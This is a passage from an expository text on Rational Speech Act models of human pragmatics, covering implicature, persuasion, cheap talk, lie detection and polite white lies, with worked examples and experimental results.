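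literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ T(u, s) × P(s)

pragmatic speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u, s)), where U(u, s) = ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)

pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

The literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false and keeps his prior for the rest. He is a starting point for the calculation and isn't meant to describe real listeners.

The pragmatic speaker chooses her words to increase her utility, U. It is higher when her words would lead the literal listener to give the true state a high probability, and lower when the utterance has a high cost, C, for instance because it is long. The rationality parameter, α, controls how consistently she picks the utterance with the highest utility. When α is zero, she picks at random among the true utterances, and as α grows, she comes closer to always picking the best one. She never says anything false, because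 the literal listener would then give the true state a probability of zero, and her utility includes the logarithm of that probability, which would be minus infinity. If costs are zero, she chooses each utterance with probability proportional to L₀(s | u) raised to the power α.

The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' theorem to infer the state from this speaker's utterance. S₁ specifies the probability of the utterance in each state, so it replaces the hit rate and false alarm rate. These probabilities follow from the speaker's aims, which in this version are only to inform and to be brief.

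Suppose that "Alex ate some but not all" and "Alex ate all" are equally likely, and that his mother can say "some" or "all" equally easily. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each state a probability of 0.5. If Alex left a few cookies, "some" is the only true thing she can say. If he ate them all, she chooses between "some" and "all" in the proportion 0.5 to 1 when α is 1, so she says "some" one time in three. The pragmatic listener's belief in "not all" is therefore 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. When α is 4, the proportion is 1 to 16, so she says "some" one time in 17 and the pragmatic listener's belief is 0.94.

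### The reference game

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested a model of this kind with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group of people imagined referring to a particular object and bet on which of two words they would use. Another group was told that someone had used a word such as "blue", and bet on which object the person meant. A third group did the same task but was told only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word. The third group's bets measured how much each object stood out, and Frank and Goodman used them as the prior.

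Their speaker chooses a true word with a probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits, which is the pragmatic speaker above with α at 1, no costs and a literal listener who thinks every object equally likely beforehand. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, work through the three objects:

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
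|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| green square | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6. The square is more likely than the circle because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

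The predictions for speakers correlated at 0.98 with the average bets of 206 people. When Frank and Goodman combined the speaker model with the measured prior, the predictions correlated at 0.99 with the bets of the 263 listeners, compared with only 0.19 for the prior alone.

The correlation of 0.99 overstates how well the model does, since almost any theory would predict that nobody who hears "blue" bets on a green square. When Frank and Goodman left out predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high. But it is based on average bets, which don't show whether individuals bet as the model predicts. The average bet on the blue square would be 60 per cent if everyone put 60 per cent on it, and also if six people in ten bet everything on the square and the rest bet everything on the circle.

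As Scontras and colleagues point out, a listener can draw the implicature against the blue circle and still think the circle more likely than the blue square, if the prior favors the circle enough. Suppose people are twice as likely to refer to the circle as to the square. A listener who takes "blue" literally then gives the circle a probability of 0.67, and one who reasons about Frank and Goodman's speaker gives it 0.57.

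### When the speaker has seen only part of the evidence

Grice's reasoning about "some" needs the premise that the speaker knows whether "all" is true. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, built that premise into the model as something that can vary. If the speaker has made an observation o that leaves her uncertain about the state, she averages the utility over the states she still considers possible:

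U(u, o) = Σ P(s | o) × ln L₀(s | u)

Here Σ means that she adds up the terms for all the states. An utterance that is false in any state she considers possible has a utility of minus infinity, so she won't use it. The listener knows how much she looked at but not what she saw. He therefore adds up the possible observations, each weighted by its probability in the state in question:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × Σ S₁(u | o) × P(o | s)

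Suppose there are three apples, the number of red ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the speaker can say that none, some or all of them are red. With α at 1, a listener who hears "Some are red" should believe the following:

| Apples the speaker looked at | One is red | Two are red | All three are red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

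Suppose a speaker has looked at all three objects and found them red. A literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1/3 if she said "some" and 1 if she said "all". She chooses between the words in proportion to these probabilities, so she says "some" one time in four. If only one or two are red, she always says "some". Given that she said "some", the probability that all three are red is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1 + 1), or 1/9.

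A speaker who has looked at only one of the three apples can't say "all", because she doesn't know about the other two, and she can say "some" only if the apple she saw was red. From "some", the listener therefore learns only that she saw a red apple, which is three times as likely if all three are red as if only one is. The listener no longer infers the implicature "not all", and gives three red apples a higher probability than the 0.33 a literal listener would.

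Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this on fifty people, using stories such as one about Laura, whose company receives letters that almost always contain cheques. Three letters have arrived. Laura says on the phone how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of cheques, and also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number. On average, they bet $93 that she knew it if she had looked at all three letters, $35 if she had looked at two and $27 if she had looked at one.

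Some people evidently thought that Laura had other ways to find out, so the main comparison excluded answers in which the bet on her knowledge was less than $70 in the expected direction. This kept 44 of the 50 answers for three letters, 29 for two and 32 for one. When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three cheques than on two, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. When she had looked at one or two letters, there was no significant difference. With only about thirty answers in each of these conditions, the comparison could have missed a weak implicature.

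A second experiment with another fifty people provides stronger evidence, because the model predicted a more specific pattern. This time Laura gave a number, as in "1 of the letters". Goodman and Stuhlmüller assumed that "one" literally means "at least one". If Laura has looked at two letters and says that one has a cheque, the letter she hasn't opened may have one too, but she would probably have said "two" if both she saw had cheques. For the apples, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.36 for one, 0.43 for two and 0.21 for three. Participants bet more on one cheque than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two.

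These results count against theories in which grammar alone turns "some" into "some but not all", whatever the speaker knows, but grammar may still play a part. Degen describes a model by Michael Franke and Leon Bergen in which grammar supplies several possible readings and RSA reasoning chooses among them. It explained a set of judgements about more complex sentences better than either approach alone.

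### "Might", "probably" and "around"

A speaker can also indicate how sure she is by her choice of words. In Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke's *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), a speaker can say that something is likely if she gives it a probability above a half, and can assert it outright only above a higher threshold. The baker can be modelled in the same way. Suppose that, as far as the detective knows, the baker's confidence that she saw Forbes is equally likely to be 5, 15, 25 or any further step up to 95 per cent. She can say "It might have been Forbes" at every level, "It was probably Forbes" above 50 per cent, and "It was Forbes" only at 95. With α at 1 and no costs, her words reveal this much about her average confidence:

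| The baker's words | Taken literally | Given what else she could have said | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It might have been Forbes" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| "It was probably Forbes" | 0.75 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| "It was Forbes" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 |

The last column assumes that the baker is well calibrated at every level of confidence. For example, she is right about 70 per cent of the things she is 70 per cent sure of. The detective, whose probability was 0.5 before the baker spoke, can then adopt the baker's average confidence as her own probability. If "It looked like Forbes" is about as strong as "probably", the neighbour who changed it to "It was Forbes" raised the statement's likelihood ratio from 2.5 to 19.

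In this example, "might" lowers the detective's probability that it was Forbes, because the baker could have said something stronger whenever she was more than half sure. But if the detective had thought there was an even chance that the baker would rule Forbes out completely, that probability would have started at 0.25, and "might" would have raised it to 0.35.

In *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty*, Sbardolini (2021) describes two people, Shiv and Logan, who want to spend the weekend together, in a café if it rains and on the beach if it doesn't. Shiv thinks it will rain but expects Logan to think it will be sunny. If she says that it might rain, he will naturally take her to be suggesting the café. Sbardolini argues that admitting uncertainty this way can help people coordinate when the listener would think a flat assertion was mistaken. The argument is theoretical,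 and Sbardolini reports no experiment.

Saying "if" can also reveal a speaker's uncertainty. Suppose an epidemiologist says that a conference will take place in person if the pandemic is over next year. Had she known that the pandemic would be over, she could have made a stronger statement. Grusdt and colleagues use this to explain why listeners infer that she doesn't know whether it will be.

The word "around" conveys which numbers a speaker thinks more likely. A guest who is asked how many people came to a party may be certain only that the number was between 40 and 100, but think 70 the most likely. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that "around 70" can then be more informative than any precise range she could safely give. They take "around n" to mean "within some distance of n", where the listener doesn't know the distance. The closer a number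 is to n, the more of the possible distances include it, so the listener's belief peaks at n.

They illustrate this with a number from 0 to 8. All the beliefs are symmetrical around 4, so where a row names two numbers, each of them has the probability shown:

| Number | Speaker's belief | Listener's, after "between 1 and 7" | Listener's, after "around 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
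| 3 and 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

To compare the two sentences, Égré and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much more surprised the listener would be than the speaker, on average, if both learned the true number. It is the sum, over all the numbers, of the speaker's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of her probability to the listener's. The divergence is 0.89 for "between 1 and 7" and 0.65 for "around 4", so the vague sentence brings the listener closer to what the speaker believes. Choosing the sentence with the lowest divergence is the same as maximising Goodman and Stuhlmüller's averaged utility. A pragmatic listener can also infer from the choice of "around" over "between" that the speaker's belief has a peak.

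The comparison leaves out sentences that state a confidence level. "I'm 96 per cent sure that it was between 3 and 5" would reduce the divergence to about 0.24. Égré and colleagues reply that such sentences are complicated and require the speaker to be explicit about her own state of mind. Their reply seems fair for conversation at a party, but less so for a witness statement.

### What the modeller has to choose

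Each of these results depends on choices the modeller makes before calculating anything. The table shows how changing one choice at a time affects the belief that Alex left some cookies. The two states are equally likely and α is 1, except where a row gives different values.

| Model | Belief in "not all" after "some" |
|---|---|
| as before | 0.75 |
| α is 4 | 0.94 |
| the mother could also have said "some but not all", at no cost | 0.50 |
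| the same, but "some but not all" has a cost of 2 | 0.70 |
| the prior probability that Alex ate them all is 0.9 | 0.19 |
| someone had asked whether Alex ate any cookies | 0.67 |
| speaker and listener reason one level deeper | 0.83 |

The list of alternatives the speaker could have used matters most. If "some but not all" carries no penalty for its length, a mother whose son left a few cookies would often say that instead, and "some" no longer favours either state. Penalising the longer phrase restores most of the implicature, but the modeller has to choose the size of the penalty. The baker's "might" is just as sensitive to the list. If she could also have said "It probably wasn't Forbes" and "It wasn't Forbes", at levels that mirror those for the positive sentences, her average confidence when she says "might" rises from 0.35 to 0.50.

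Degen accepts that RSA is not a theory of alternatives, but regards this as an advantage because researchers can try different lists of alternatives and see which one fits people's behaviour. In some experiments, for example, people found "some" a less natural description of a small set when number words such as "two" and "three" were available. An RSA speaker with those words on her list would also say "some" less often. This is a good reply as long as the researcher tests the chosen list on new data, because a list's fit to the experiment it was chosen to match is little evidence that the theory is right.

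The prior has caused more trouble for the model. Most people are nearly certain that marbles thrown into a pool will sink. The basic model therefore predicts that someone who hears "Some of the marbles sank" will still think that all of them probably did. Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman found in 2015 that prior beliefs influence how people interpret "some" less than the model predicts. They added a latent variable, which the listener has to infer without observing it, for whether the situation is normal. After an odd remark, the listener considers an abnormal situation more likely and gives less weight to his usual expectations. The extended model matched people's judgements about both the outcome and how normal the situation was. It is a plausible account of how people react to strange remarks, but the variable was added after the basic model had made a wrong prediction.

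The row about deeper reasoning adds a speaker who chooses her words for the pragmatic listener, and a listener who interprets her choice. This gives 0.83, exactly what the ordinary model gives when α is 2. A researcher therefore can't tell from a single judgement about "some" whether people reason more deeply or choose their words more consistently.

### Whether the fit means much

Grusdt and colleagues call α a free parameter, so a researcher can choose its value after seeing the data, which makes a close match between a model and the strength of one implicature weaker evidence for the model. But some predictions hold at every value of α. In the basic example with two states, the belief in "not all" can't fall below 0.67, because even a speaker who picks at random among true sentences says "some" more often when it is the only true one. For the speaker who has seen one apple or two, the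 table's figures don't change with α, since "some" is the only one of the three sentences she can use. Frank and Goodman's original formula had no parameter to adjust. The best evidence for RSA models comes from predictions of this kind, and from experiments in which a single value of α has to fit many conditions.

Researchers also disagree about what a participant's answer measures. Degen notes that some compare participants' judgments of whether a sentence is true with the modeled speaker's probabilities, while others compare them with the modeled listener's. Two researchers can therefore draw different conclusions about the same model from the same data.

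The models have mostly dealt with small worlds, where every state and every possible sentence can be listed. In larger worlds the exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so if people reason this way, they must use some shortcut. People also begin to interpret a sentence before it ends, while most RSA models compare whole sentences. Researchers have since built versions that work word by word, and others that take literal meanings from neural language models, which can handle descriptions of images and spatial instructions. Degen thinks this work has only begun.

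People also differ in how far they reason. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, found that logical ability and the ability to reason about other people's mental states predict performance in reference games, while working memory doesn't. She also asked participants to explain their strategies, and found that visual features of the pictures used in several earlier studies had let people choose the right object without pragmatic reasoning. A version with geometric shapes and colours, like Frank and Goodman's objects, was less prone to this problem.

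In Mayn's other experiments, listeners adjusted quickly to particular speakers. They may take an ambiguous utterance literally if they think the speaker isn't competent or cooperative enough to have intended more. An RSA model can represent this as uncertainty about α. Suppose the listener thinks Alex's mother is equally likely to be careless, picking at random among true sentences, or careful, with an α of 4. When she says "some", he should assign a probability of 0.78 to Alex having left a few cookies, compared with 0.94 if he were sure she was careful.

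## Speakers who want to persuade or deceive

Alex's mother might choose her words carelessly, but the model took for granted that she wanted her listener to know what had happened to the cookies. A prosecutor wants the jury to believe that the defendant is guilty, whether or not he is. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, add this aim to the speaker's utility:

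U(u, s) = ln L₀(s | u) + β × ln L₀(goal | u)

The term ln L₀(s | u) is the informative speaker's utility, without utterance costs. The other term rises with the literal listener's belief in whatever the speaker wants him to believe, and β is the weight she gives to persuading him. When β is zero, she only tries to inform him. Even when β is large, she never says anything false, so she persuades by choosing which true things to say.

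### An advocate with five facts

Suppose the police have five pieces of evidence about Forbes, and the prosecutor may show the jury only one. Each piece has a 0.5 probability of being strong if he is guilty and a 0.2 probability if he is innocent, independently of the others. If the prosecutor picked one at random, a strong piece would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a weak piece would have a ratio of 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63.

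But suppose she shows a strong piece whenever there is one. The jury then sees a weak piece only if all five are weak, so the likelihood ratios are

(1 − 0.5⁵) / (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.969/0.672 = 1.44 for a strong piece

0.5⁵ / 0.8⁵ = 0.031/0.328 = 0.095 for a weak piece

Suppose a prosecutor shows a juror the strongest of five pieces of evidence. If the juror started with a 0.5 probability of guilt, a strong piece should raise it to only 0.59, compared with 0.71 if the prosecutor had picked the piece at random. A weak piece favors innocence by more than 10 to 1, because it means the other four are weak too.

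These two prosecutors correspond to a β of zero and a very large β. A prosecutor with a β in between favours strong pieces of evidence but doesn't always choose one. A literal listener who started at 0.5 would give guilt a probability of 0.71 after a strong piece and 0.38 after a weak one. When α is 1 and β is 2, the prosecutor is therefore about (0.71/0.38)², or 3.4, times as likely to choose a particular strong piece as a particular weak one.

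| Weight on persuasion (β) | Likelihood ratio of a strong piece | Likelihood ratio of a weak piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| very large | 1.44 | 0.095 |

If a determined prosecutor had twenty pieces of evidence to choose from, a strong piece would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, since almost any case would contain at least one. The jury can respond by asking to see more pieces. If she has to show two of her five, two strong pieces have a ratio of 3.1, while one strong and one weak have a ratio of 0.38.

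Evidence that favours guilt can also backfire. Suppose each piece of evidence has a 0.3 probability of being mildly incriminating if Forbes is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent, and the other weak pieces point to his innocence. A mildly incriminating piece picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of guilt. But the determined prosecutor shows one only when she has nothing strong, which happens with a probability of 0.5⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.031 if he is guilty and 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 0.25 if he is innocent. When she shows one, it therefore favours innocence by about 8 to 1.

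Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. Faint praise works similarly. A referee who writes only that James has very good handwriting hurts his chances, but Barnett and colleagues note that this happens only if she would have known about any other merits he had.

### The stick contest

Barnett and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on what listeners expect of the speaker. They used a game in which a judge decides whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each reveals one to the judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". The judge knows which answer each contestant wants.

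If every length is equally likely, a judge who takes a 6-inch stick at face value should give "longer" a probability of 0.58. If he thinks the contestant arguing for "longer" has shown the longest stick, he should infer that the other four are all under 6 inches, and the probability drops to 0.04.

The 723 participants first said which of five example sticks each contestant would choose to show. Then, as judges, they saw a stick and used a slider to rate their belief in the contestant's case, with 50 as neutral. When the stick was only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, the 67 per cent who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick gave an average rating of 34.7. The other 33 per cent, who had expected a weaker stick, averaged 50.1. So the effect appeared only among people who expected the speaker to show her best evidence, and even they reacted far less than they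 would have in the extreme case, with its value of 0.04.

Barnett and colleagues also compared their model with theories that do not model the speaker. In one of these, listeners expect any argument to meet a minimum standard and count it against the conclusion if it falls short. This theory and an RSA model that treated all participants alike both scored −13.3 on a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better. An RSA model that took account of what each person had expected scored −16.4. The difference of about 3 points is small given that each score has a standard error of about 9, and the better-scoring model was the only one that used the answers from the first part of the experiment.

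The difference between the two groups is better evidence, since theories that don't model the speaker give no reason to expect it. But the experimenters measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were trying. Some participants may also have reasoned a step further and expected a clever contestant to hold back her strongest stick to seem neutral.

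### When the listener can check the facts

Economists have also studied sellers who, unlike the prosecutor, may show nothing. Suppose a used car is worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 or £4,000, each equally likely. The seller has an inspector's certificate that states the car's value, which he can show or withhold but can't forge. Buyers pay what they expect the car to be worth.

If every seller withheld his certificate, buyers would pay £2,500. Sellers with cars worth £3,000 or £4,000 would do better to show theirs. Only sellers of the two cheaper kinds would then withhold their certificates, so the price without a certificate would fall to £1,500. The seller of a £2,000 car would then show his too. Buyers who see no certificate can therefore conclude that the car is worth £1,000.

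Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves this result for a more general sale, with an argument he credits to Sanford Grossman. A seller can always get what his car is worth by showing the certificate, so no seller has to accept less. Buyers who judge correctly pay, on average, what the cars are worth, so no seller can get more either. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's facts. The seller can then do no better than to show the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. The prosecutor who shows only her best piece of evidence is an example.

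The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has a certificate. Milgrom calls this an extreme assumption, because it amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If only half of sellers have a certificate, and having one doesn't depend on the car's value, a silent seller may have nothing to show. Buyers then pay £2,167 for a car whose seller shows no certificate, so sellers whose certificates say £1,000 or £2,000 gain by hiding them.

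Listeners also have to be suspicious enough, and many are not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment with a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Listeners can also be too suspicious, because silence is sometimes a good sign. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that when the listener has some information of her own, the people with most reason to announce a piece of good news are the worst of those who have it, so announcing it can make a person look bad. They tested their predictions by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

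### When the listener can't check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. Suppose the wear on a customer's brake pads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and only the mechanic can measure it. The customer wants to spend £1 for each per cent of wear. The mechanic wants her to spend £10 more than that, and he dislikes her spending too much as much as he dislikes her spending too little by the same amount.

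He can't credibly give her an exact figure. If she believed him, he would add 10 to the true figure, and if she subtracted 10, he would add 20. But he can credibly say "light wear" for anything below 30 per cent and "heavy wear" for anything above it. She responds by spending £15 or £65, the averages for the two ranges. When the wear is exactly 30 per cent, he wants her to spend £40, which is £25 away from both amounts, so he doesn't mind which he says. Below 30 per cent he prefers £15 and above it £65, so he has no reason to say the wrong one.

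To find the boundary, call it x. The mechanic wants x + 10 there, which has to be halfway between x/2 and (x + 100)/2. This gives x = 30. The same method gives the largest number of different statements he can credibly make when he wants more or less extra spending:

| Extra spending he wants | Credible statements | Share of her uncertainty (variance) that remains |
|---|---|---|
| £25 | 1 | 100% |
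| £10 | 2 | 37% |
| £5 | 3 | 19% |

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's in effect reports only which range the truth lies in, in every equilibrium. If a single range covers all the possibilities, the speaker conveys nothing. Under further assumptions, both sides would choose the finest possible division into ranges if they had to agree on one before the speaker learned the truth, and the listener does better as their interests converge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct one.

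According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, neither gains more from talking than from babbling.

A real customer seldom knows how much extra the mechanic wants her to spend. If she thinks it is £10 when it is £25, she still spends £65 when he says "heavy wear", and he now says it for any wear above 15 per cent. If she is too suspicious and ignores everything he says, he has no reason to say anything informative, and nothing he does will show her that she was wrong.

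The model also assumes that the speaker doesn't mind lying and won't suffer if someone finds out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most speakers are somewhere in between, since they can lie but doing so has some downside for them.

### Liars and lie detectors

A liar who risks getting caught has to decide how big a lie to tell. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, studied this decision with a game. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The receiver can see the mix in the box but not the draw, and accepts or rejects the report. If he accepts, the sender scores a point for each red marble she reported and he scores a point for each blue one. If he rejects a lie, he gains 5 points and she loses 5.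 If he rejects a true report, both score as if he had accepted it, but he then loses 5 points.

The instructions were to win by as many points as possible. To do this, the receiver should reject a report of k red marbles if the probability that it is a lie exceeds 5/(5 + 2k), which is 0.26 for a report of 7. Suppose he thinks that a sender who draws fewer than 7 says "seven" a tenth of the time, and that one who draws 7 always says so. If half the marbles in the box are red, the sender draws 7 with probability 0.12 and fewer with probability 0.83. The probability that the report is a lie is therefore 0.083/(0.083 + 0.117), or 0.41, and the receiver should reject it. If 80 per cent of the marbles are red, the probability of a lie is only 0.06, and he should accept the report.

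A sender who foresees this will tell bigger lies when the box has more red marbles. The receiver can foresee that too, and the reasoning may cycle without settling. Oey and colleagues handle this by having each player assign probabilities to the several depths to which the opponent might reason, then choose the best response given those probabilities.

In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds in alternating roles against a computer they took for a person. They lied more often when the truth was worse for them. Their lies also grew with the share of red marbles in the box. For a draw of 5 red marbles, the fitted average false report was 4.8 when 20 per cent of the box was red, 5.5 at 50 per cent and 6.3 at 80 per cent. If people avoided large lies only to keep a good opinion of themselves, the mix in the box should have made no difference.

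The figure of 4.8 is odd, since a sender who has drawn 5 gains nothing by reporting fewer. The experimenters counted every false report as a lie, including mistakes, and senders rarely drew 5 from that box. The trend across the boxes is more informative than any single average.

Receivers considered both plausibility and motive. When half the box was red, they were most likely to accept a report of 3.6 red marbles if the sender wanted red, and 6.6 if the sender wanted blue. A receiver who considered only chance would have been most likely to accept a report of 5.

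Senders in that experiment might have adjusted their lies to what they themselves found plausible. To test this, Oey and colleagues ran another experiment with 258 students, in which the sender saw the whole box but the receiver saw only part of it through a window. The lies depended much more on the mix the receiver saw than on the true mix, which explained almost none of the variation. Senders also lied more often when the window made high numbers look plausible. This is good evidence that people design lies for a particular listener, though the stakes were low and the results are averages that may not describe any one player. Taking turns as sender and receiver may also have prompted people to think about the other player's perspective.

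### Getting the motive wrong

Adjusting for a speaker's motive helps only if the listener has the motive roughly right. Suppose a juror starts with a 0.5 probability that Forbes is guilty and sees one of the five pieces of evidence about him. The speaker may have picked it at random, or may be an advocate for guilt or for innocence who always shows the piece that most helps their side. The table gives the juror's average error, which is the squared difference between her belief and the truth (1 if Forbes is guilty, 0 if he isn't). A juror who ignores the speaker has an error of 0.250.

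| What the juror assumes | Speaker picks at random | Speaker argues for guilt | Speaker argues for innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.259 |
| arguing for guilt | 0.288 | 0.213 | 0.410 |
| arguing for innocence | 0.259 | 0.373 | 0.246 |
| each equally likely | 0.228 | 0.233 | 0.254 |

In five of the six cases where the juror is sure of the wrong motive, she would have done better to ignore the speaker. The worst case is a defence lawyer whom she takes for a prosecutor. He shows a weak piece of evidence whenever he has one, which is nearly always, so its likelihood ratio is 0.97 and it should hardly change her belief. But she thinks it is the best evidence a prosecutor could find, and lowers her belief from 0.5 to 0.09.

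A juror can make a larger error by being too suspicious than by being too trusting. Her error is 0.288 if she mistakes a speaker who picks evidence at random for a prosecutor, but only 0.241 if she mistakes a prosecutor for a speaker who picks at random. This depends on how many pieces of evidence there are to choose from. If the prosecutor has twenty, the trusting juror's error rises to 0.294.

A juror who correctly identifies the speaker as a prosecutor scores 0.213, better than anyone could do with a randomly chosen piece of evidence, because the best of five pieces reveals something about the other four. If she doesn't know the speaker's motive, she can treat it as a latent variable (bottom row). She then does nearly as well as if she had known the speaker was picking at random. When the speaker argues for innocence, she does only slightly worse than if she had ignored him.

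## Politeness and white lies

A woman who tells a friend that his bad poem is good is telling a white lie. Like the prosecutor who chose her evidence to win her case, she is trying to change what her listener believes, but she does it for his sake. The poet, like the juror, has to judge from the words of someone who wants to do more than inform him. Kindness can even reverse the usual implicature of "some", which is "not all". If she tells him that some people disliked the poem, he may suspect that everyone did.

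The usual explanation of such remarks relies on the idea of face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's public self-image. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, based a theory on it that was meant to explain why speakers of different languages are polite in such similar ways, though other scholars dispute that the theory holds everywhere. The theory divides face into two wants. As HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) defines them, positive face is the desire to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the desire to be independent and not imposed upon. An order threatens the listener's negative face, and "Your poem was terrible" threatens his positive face. Speakers say a message plainly when it threatens nobody's face, and they become more indirect as the threat grows.

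### A speaker who wants to be truthful and kind

The theory doesn't say how much truth a speaker will give up for how much kindness. An RSA model can, if kindness becomes part of the speaker's utility. Suppose a poem is either good or bad, with equal probability, and the speaker can call it "good" or "bad". Her utility is

U(u, s) = w × ln L₀(s | u) + (1 − w) × L₀(good | u)

The first term is the informative speaker's utility. The second is the literal listener's belief that the poem is good, which stands for how pleased the listener will be. The weight w runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about the listener's feelings, to 1, for one who cares only about informing him.

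Unlike the speakers in the earlier models, this one can lie, because her literal listener allows for some loose use of words. He gives the poem a 0.9 probability of being good after hearing "good" and a 0.1 probability after hearing "bad", so the penalty for a lie is large but finite.

When w is 0.5 and α is 1, calling a bad poem "good" has a utility of 0.5 × ln 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or −0.70, and calling it "bad" has a utility of almost zero. The speaker therefore says "good" with probability e^(−0.70)/(e^(−0.70) + 1), or about 0.33. If the poem is good, she says "good" with probability 0.82. A listener who knows the speaker's w and hears "good" should assign a probability of 0.82/(0.82 + 0.33), or 0.71, to the poem being good.

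| w | Says "good" of a good poem | Says "good" of a bad poem | Belief that it is good, after "good" | Belief that it is bad, after "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

When w is below 0.27, she tells a white lie about a bad poem more than half the time. When w is zero, she praises good and bad poems equally often, so her praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.

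The bottom right figure is surprisingly low, since a poem is probably bad if someone who hates to hurt people says so. It is low because a speaker with an α of 1 picks her words rather haphazardly, so her criticism is often a slip. With α at 10, her "bad" raises the probability that the poem is bad to 0.99, while her "good" leaves it at 0.50.

### Why anyone says "It wasn't terrible"

People also avoid choosing between a lie and a hurtful truth by saying something vague. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) studied judgments that use "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", with or without "not", to describe performances that deserve from zero to three hearts. "Not terrible" is an odd thing to say about a performance worth no hearts, because it is longer and less informative than "terrible" and less flattering than "amazing".

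A speaker with only two goals does have some use for it. *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, an online tutorial, gives the fitted literal meaning of each phrase and a cost for "not". With those figures, the phrase with the highest utility for a poem worth no hearts depends on the weight she gives to informing the poet:

| Weight on informing | Best phrase |
|---|---|
| below 0.15 | amazing |
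| 0.15 to 0.25 | good |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | not terrible |
| 0.35 to 0.38 | bad |
| above 0.38 | terrible |

So "not terrible" is the best choice only for a narrow range of weights, and even there it is only slightly better than the alternatives. With a weight of 0.3 and an α of 4, she would choose it about a quarter of the time.

Yoon and colleagues propose that a speaker who can't be both honest and kind tries at least to look as if she cares about both. Their speaker therefore thinks about a pragmatic listener who hears her remark and infers two things, how good the poem is and what w she has. Her utility is

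U(u, s) = ω₁ × ln L₁(s | u) + ω₂ × E(hearts | u) + ω₃ × ln L₁(w | u) − C(u)

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ add up to 1. E(hearts | u) is the number of hearts the listener expects after the remark. In the third term, w is the balance between honesty and kindness that she wants him to think she has, which may differ from her actual balance.

A speaker who wants to look purely honest should say "terrible", because nobody says that to be nice, while one who wants to look purely kind should gush. "Not terrible" suits a speaker who wants the listener to think she cares about both honesty and kindness, since a flatterer would have said something warmer and a blunt critic something harsher. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone who wants to look honest should be more negative than someone who simply is honest, and that a group whose members all want to look honest could therefore become harsher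 and harsher.

### What people chose

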